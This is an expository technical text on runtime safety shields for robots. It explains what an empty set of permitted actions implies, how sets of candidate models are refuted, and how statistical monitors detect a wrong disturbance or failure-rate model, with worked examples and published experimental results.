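Slack variables and fallback rules keep a robot acting when no action passes the shield's test, but they do not explain why none passed. If a theorem guarantees at least one permitted action under certain assumptions, an empty set of permitted actions means that at least one of those assumptions has failed. Without such a theorem, the set can be empty even though the model is exactly right.

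### When an empty set refutes an assumption

Many predictive controllers have a guarantee called recursive feasibility. *Guaranteed Robust Nonlinear MPC via Disturbance Feedback* (2025) proves that if the controller's optimisation has a solution at one step, it also has one at the next, provided that the real system stays within the assumed uncertainty. *Data-Driven Sparse Identification and Robust Tube-Based Predictive Control for Multivariable Chaotic Systems* (2026) proves that if a solution exists when the controller takes over, one exists at every later step for every disturbance within the bound. If such a controller starts with a solution and later has none, one of the theorem's assumptions is false or the solver has failed.

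The braking robot gives a concrete case. With b = 1.4 m/s² and disturbances of up to 0.6 m/s², full braking satisfies the constraint at h = 0 at every speed, so h should never become negative. Suppose the robot is driving at 1 m/s and the filter finds that h is −0.02 m, where no braking within the 2 m/s² limit is enough. There are several possible reasons:

- A steep slope adds more than 0.6 m/s².
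- The brakes deliver less than 2 m/s².
- The distance sensor gave a wrong or outdated value.
- The filter's solver failed or finished too late.

An empty set does not show why it is empty, so the robot needs further checks. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, recommends monitoring the age of sensor data, the uncertainty of state estimates, the gap between predicted and observed motion, and the feasibility of commands. If the robot decelerates at only 1.1 m/s² under full braking, the shortfall is 0.9 m/s², which exceeds the assumed maximum of 0.6 m/s². This suggests a problem with the slope or the brakes, but does not show which.

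Some filters detect an empty set reliably without guaranteeing that it cannot occur. Fikri calculates a "feasibility reserve" for the balancing robot, and a negative value proves that no torque satisfies all the constraints. The safety proof applies only while the reserve is not negative. A separate condition shows in advance that the motor is strong enough throughout a region of states. A negative reserve refutes an assumption only where this condition holds. That assumption may be the limit on how fast the disturbance changes or the bound on the model error, for example. The proof also leaves out measurement noise and errors in the motor's assumed effect, so either could also cause a negative reserve.

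*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that filters that look only at the current step can be left with no allowed input because of actuator limits, conflicting constraints or robust margins. Each of these can happen even when the model is correct. A memoryless threshold shield can also be left with no allowed action under a correct model, as in the icy staircase example.

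How often the robot reaches such a state can still be evidence that the model is wrong. In the model, the action leads to the ice with probability 0.04. If the robot takes the action 20 times and lands on the ice five times, the model is probably wrong, because five or more landings would have a probability of only about 0.001 under the model. But this evidence comes from the observed frequency, so it would be just as strong if the shield permitted every action on the ice.

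A non-empty set is weak evidence that the model is right. If the slope adds 0.9 m/s² while the robot is far from the wall, the filter still lets it coast. The set becomes empty only near the wall, when little time is left. Comparing predicted with observed motion could reveal the problem the first time the robot brakes. But according to *Physical AI*, small tracking errors do not prove a model valid.

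### A budget shield can stay non-empty under a wrong model

The robust shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues calculates its budgets from the model alone, so it always permits at least one choice, even when the model is wrong.

Suppose the floor becomes wet and 40% of aisle crossings now fail. The shield still assigns the junction a budget of 0.094 and permits the aisle, so the permitted set never becomes empty. Half of all runs reach the junction, so a robot that always takes the aisle now fails in 20% of runs, four times the limit of 0.05.

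Such a shield needs a separate test of its model. If the robot makes a transition that has probability zero in every model in the set, none of those models can be right. The wet aisle produces no such transition, because occasional failures were always possible, so it can only be detected statistically.

### No safe action and no remaining model

A shield can also keep several candidate models and discard those that the data contradict. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, developed an early version of this approach. Each of their models comes with a computer-checked safety proof and two tests derived from it. The control test determines whether an action is safe in the current state under that model, and the model test determines whether an observed transition is possible under it. At each step, the algorithm does the following:

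1. It discards every model under which the last transition was impossible.
2. It permits only the actions that are safe under all remaining models.
3. It lets the learning algorithm choose one of them.

If the original set contains the true model, the algorithm never discards that model, because every real transition is possible under it. Every permitted action is then safe under the true model. Fulton and Platzer use this to prove that the system always stays safe. They also assume "action availability" without proof, meaning that in every state at least one action is safe under all remaining models.

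A set can therefore become empty in two ways. Suppose a car can no longer stop in front of a pedestrian but can still swerve. Under one model the pedestrian is about to walk left, so only swerving right is safe, but under the other the pedestrian is about to walk right, so only swerving left is safe.

| Models left | Actions safe under all of them | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Both | None | The data do not yet show which model is right |
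| One | One | The car can take that model's safe action |
| None | Undefined | The true model was not in the original set |

If the pedestrian starts to walk left, only one model still fits, and the car can swerve right. If the pedestrian stands still, neither model fits, so the designer's whole family of models is wrong.

The published algorithm permits an action if no remaining model classes it as unsafe. When no models remain, every action meets that condition, so the algorithm permits them all. This is dangerous, and an implementation should therefore check for an empty set of models before it computes the permitted actions.

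A single bad measurement can also make the algorithm discard the true model permanently. Designers can reduce this risk by allowing for noise in each model, but a model that allows more noise is harder to refute. Fulton and Platzer provide an automatic procedure that adds a disturbance term to a model and adapts the safety proof to match.

Their algorithm can also experiment by favouring safe actions whose outcome would rule out a model. If every state offers such an action for each wrong model, the probability of discarding all the wrong models approaches 1. In the pedestrian example, no safe experiment exists because each swerve is unsafe under one of the models, so the car would have had to slow down and observe earlier.

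Fulton and Platzer tested the method on a simulated cruise control in which an unknown factor changed the effect of the car's acceleration commands. The factor stayed constant within each episode but could change between episodes. Over 1,000 training episodes, the method never crashed, whereas their previous method crashed 204 times and earned less reward. In another simulation, a car had to cross an intersection and then avoid a pedestrian who might step onto a crosswalk. The method restored the full set of models at the start of the second task, because models discarded at the intersection might be right for the pedestrian. Fulton and Platzer assumed in these experiments that the set contained the true model, so they did not test what happens when every model in it is wrong.

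### Later methods with sets of models

Feng, Platzer and colleagues replaced the finite list of models with bounds on unknown quantities. The designer writes the remaining assumptions as explicit formulas, which at least gives an engineer a list to check after a failure. *Active Fault Identification and Robust Control for Unknown Bounded Faults* (2025) represents faults similarly. After a fault, any combination of model parameters within a known set may describe the system, and the controller narrows this set while respecting safety constraints. If no combination fits the data, the fault lies outside the designer's set or another assumption is wrong.

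*LBA-CBF* (AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues, 2026) uses a large bank of models. At each step, its filter sums each model's squared prediction errors over a short recent window. It keeps the best model and all others whose total error is within a tolerance η of the best, then permits only inputs that satisfy the barrier constraint under every model it kept. A dropped model can return when it fits recent data better, which suits changing wind or loads. The kept set is never empty because it always includes the best model, however poor that model is. To detect that the whole bank is wrong, the designer would have to check the size of the best model's error.

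A larger tolerance can only add constraints, so it never enlarges the permitted set. In simulated quadrotor flights, raising η from 0 to 0.05 increased the median closest distance to an obstacle from 16.7 to 26.7 cm.

The main simulation had 26 starting positions, five gates between obstacles, sudden wind reversals and an unknown payload that raised the mass by 30%. With 11,341 candidate models, the filter brought the vehicle safely to the goal from every start, although no candidate matched the true parameters exactly. Three adaptive filters, which estimated a single disturbance force, succeeded in 62% to 88% of runs. All their collisions happened after the filter found no permitted input near an obstacle and applied the task controller's original command. This removed the protection even though the empty set was a warning, because the task controller steered straight towards the goal and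 did not avoid obstacles.

These empty sets did not by themselves prove that the filters' models were wrong, because AL-Sunni and colleagues point out that actuator limits can leave such filters with no permitted input anyway. Their safety theorem assumes that a permitted input exists and that the filter keeps at least one model no more optimistic than reality.

### Testing a disturbance bound in flight

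A filter can respond to doubts about its model before the permitted set becomes empty. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) uses a Gaussian process to learn the disturbance in each state, and takes the central 95% of its prediction as the disturbance bound. It then computes a safety value V for every state, which is the margin to a constraint violation that the robot can always maintain under the worst disturbance within that bound. A learned policy controls the robot while V is positive, and a precomputed safe policy takes over when V reaches zero.

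Recomputing V takes seconds or minutes, so the robot needs a faster check in between. After each measurement, it updates the predicted disturbance and calculates its confidence λ that the disturbance at the current state lies within the old bound. For a single disturbance,

λ = Φ((upper bound − m) / s) − Φ((lower bound − m) / s)

Here m and s are the updated mean and standard deviation, and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If λ falls below a threshold λ₀, the safe policy takes over even though V is still positive.

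Suppose the bound is −2 to 2 m/s², with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.02, so λ starts at 0.95. If new measurements shift the mean to 1.5, λ falls to 0.69. With λ₀ = 0.8, the robot retreats even if no measurement has exceeded 2 m/s².

Acting early helps because the bound does not have to be right everywhere. Fisac and colleagues prove that the safe policy can keep the robot safe if the bound holds at every state on one contour of V between the robot and the edge of the safe set. The farther inside the set the robot is, the more such contours there are. Testing against λ only at the current state gives a local guarantee that, with probability at least λ, the safe policy keeps V from falling at that moment. Testing whole contours would give a stronger guarantee, but the joint probabilities this requires are hard to compute in flight.

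In tests of the method, real quadrotors learned to follow a changing altitude. In one flight, the first disturbance bound learned from data, using ten seconds of flying, was too narrow. The measured disturbances came close to its edge, and the safe policy repeatedly intervened to keep the vehicle away from the ground. These interventions stopped after a new bound was learned from 20 seconds of data.

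In another flight, the researchers switched on a fan near the floor after about 45 seconds. The quadrotor repeatedly struck the ground without the confidence check, but with it detected the mismatch and avoided the area near the floor. This shows that the mechanism can work, but the comparison relies on individual flights and gives no failure rate. The safe policy also came from the model that the check had flagged as unreliable. It worked here because it moved the vehicle up, where the fan's effect was weaker.

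Borquez and Fisac (2026), in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, start from the premise that a deployed system generally cannot detect when its filter's assumptions stop holding. Their filter becomes more cautious when the learned policy's observations look unfamiliar. In a racing simulation, they lowered the tyre friction from 1.05 to 0.6 without giving the filter the new value. A fixed permissive filter crashed in 10 of 60 laps. The adaptive filter and a fixed cautious filter each completed all 60, and the adaptive filter was 0.5 seconds per lap faster.

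The adaptive filter did not detect the loss of friction. Its confidence fell at sharp corners because the policy's training had not included such corners, which were also where low friction mattered most. A slippery patch on a familiar straight would leave its confidence unchanged. The approach is therefore a useful precaution but a poor substitute for checking the car's motion against the model.

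### Four failures in ten aisle crossings

The wet aisle needs a statistical test. The trials gave an upper bound of 0.088 on the aisle's failure rate. Suppose the robot then fails in four of its next ten crossings. If the failure rate were exactly 0.088, the probability of four or more failures would be about 0.008. The probability would be smaller at any lower rate, and at the originally observed rate of 0.07 it would be 0.0036.

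The result is therefore strong evidence against the whole interval, but it does not establish the reason for the mismatch. Conditions may have changed, or the original interval may have missed the true rate, as about one in forty such upper bounds can. The failures may also be clustered, for example if one spill caused all four. The calculation assumes independent crossings, so clustering would make the result less surprising.

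Routine re-estimation would mostly hide the change. Adding the new data to the old gives 74 failures in 1,010 crossings, with an upper bound of about 0.091. The ten new crossings alone give an interval of 0.12 to 0.74. Once there is good evidence of a change, the old trials no longer describe the aisle.

A robot that repeats the test will eventually raise a false alarm. Suppose it examines every batch of ten crossings and raises an alarm after four or more failures:

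| True failure rate | Chance of an alarm per batch | Average crossings until an alarm | Average failures until an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 0.4% | 2,800 | 196 |
| 0.088 | 0.8% | 1,230 | 108 |
| 0.2 | 12% | 83 | 17 |
| 0.4 | 62% | 16 | 6 |

At a rate of 0.088, which the original interval allows, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 batches is 56%. Requiring five failures instead of four would reduce this chance but delay detection, which already takes an average of 17 failures when the rate is 0.2. That delay may be acceptable for a robot that drops parcels, but it is far too long if each failure could injure someone.

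### Tests that remain valid under continual checking

The robot can keep a running score instead of examining separate batches. The score starts at 1. Each failure multiplies it by 0.4/0.088 = 4.55, and each success by 0.6/0.912 = 0.66. If the failure rate is at most 0.088, the score does not grow on average, so by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however often the robot checks it.

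Four failures and six successes give a score of about 35. This passes the threshold of 20 for a 5% false-alarm probability but not the threshold of 100 for 1%. A single planned test rejects the bound at the 1% level, but checking after every crossing requires stronger evidence. The multipliers work best for a failure rate near 0.4. At a rate of 0.2 the score tends to shrink, so the robot may never detect the change.

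Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, adapt the multipliers to recent data. They test a function B that is at least 1 outside the safe region and should not increase on average as the system moves. (This is the opposite of the sign convention for h.) If both conditions hold, the probability of ever leaving the safe region is at most the value of B at the start. After each step, the monitor multiplies its score by

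1 + λₜ × (change in B)

The monitor sets λₜ before observing the change, using a larger value if B has recently been rising and 0 if B has been falling. It needs no model of the dynamics.

They tested it on a robot arm controlled by π₀.₅, a neural network that turns images and instructions into movements. The arm had three tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate. It counted as unsafe if it left a defined workspace. The researchers introduced faults that rotated the arm's commands or pushed its hand. After an alarm, the arm stopped and locked its joints.

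The designer can set a lower threshold early in the run, which detects faults sooner but weakens the limit on false alarms:

| Alarm threshold | Limit on false-alarm probability per run | Faulty runs that left the workspace |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 83 of 180 |
| Higher at the start | 10% | 65 of 180 |
| Constant | 10% | 40 of 180 |
| Lower at the start | 27% | 19 of 180 |

Even with the lowest threshold, no fault-free run raised an alarm. Many of the remaining failures happened within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough evidence, and a limit on false alarms does not limit how long the monitor takes to gather it.

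An alarm also does not show that the system is in danger. In one simulated system, an added disturbance made B invalid and triggered alarms in 47% of a million runs, but no run left the safe region. The monitor had correctly detected that the safety argument no longer held.

The 10% limit applies to each run separately. To limit the probability of any false alarm over many runs, the designer has to divide the allowed probability among them. For a total of 5% over 100 runs, the threshold in each run rises from 20 to 2,000, so real faults take longer to detect.

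### What the robot can do after an alarm

An alarm indicates that the old model is unreliable but does not provide a better one. Widening the intervals or adding models, the obvious correction, cannot lower the worst-case risk of any action, so a robust shield that permitted nothing before will still permit nothing. Fisac and colleagues note the same effect in their method, where requiring very high confidence in the disturbance bound can leave a small or even empty safe set.

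Other responses also depend on the model in doubt. The least-risky fallback ranks actions by risk estimates that may no longer be accurate, and a stored plan loses its guarantee if the disturbance exceeded its bound. The robot needs a response that works under a wide range of models, such as full braking in the wall example, which is the best available action whatever the slope.

Stopping is not always safe. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) notes that in a home, abrupt braking may spill a hot drink, a dropped object may hurt someone, and a robot that freezes in mid-movement may become unstable. Stopping also leaves the task unfinished. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, the arm completed only 10 of the 180 faulty runs with the protective stop and 12 without it. After the researchers used the recorded runs to correct the policy's commands, the arm completed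 101, and only one run left the workspace.

For the delivery robot, the response depends on where it is when the alarm occurs. At the junction it must still choose an option or wait for an operator, and waiting is safe only if it does not block other traffic. At the depot it can stay where it is. With the aisle's new upper bound of 0.74, creeping has the lowest worst-case risk, 0.116, so the worst-case risk of leaving the depot is 0.058, above the run-level limit of 0.05. This figure assumes the thirty trials of creeping still apply. If a wet floor caused the failures in the aisle, creeping may have become more dangerous too, and someone has to inspect the floor before the robot leaves again.
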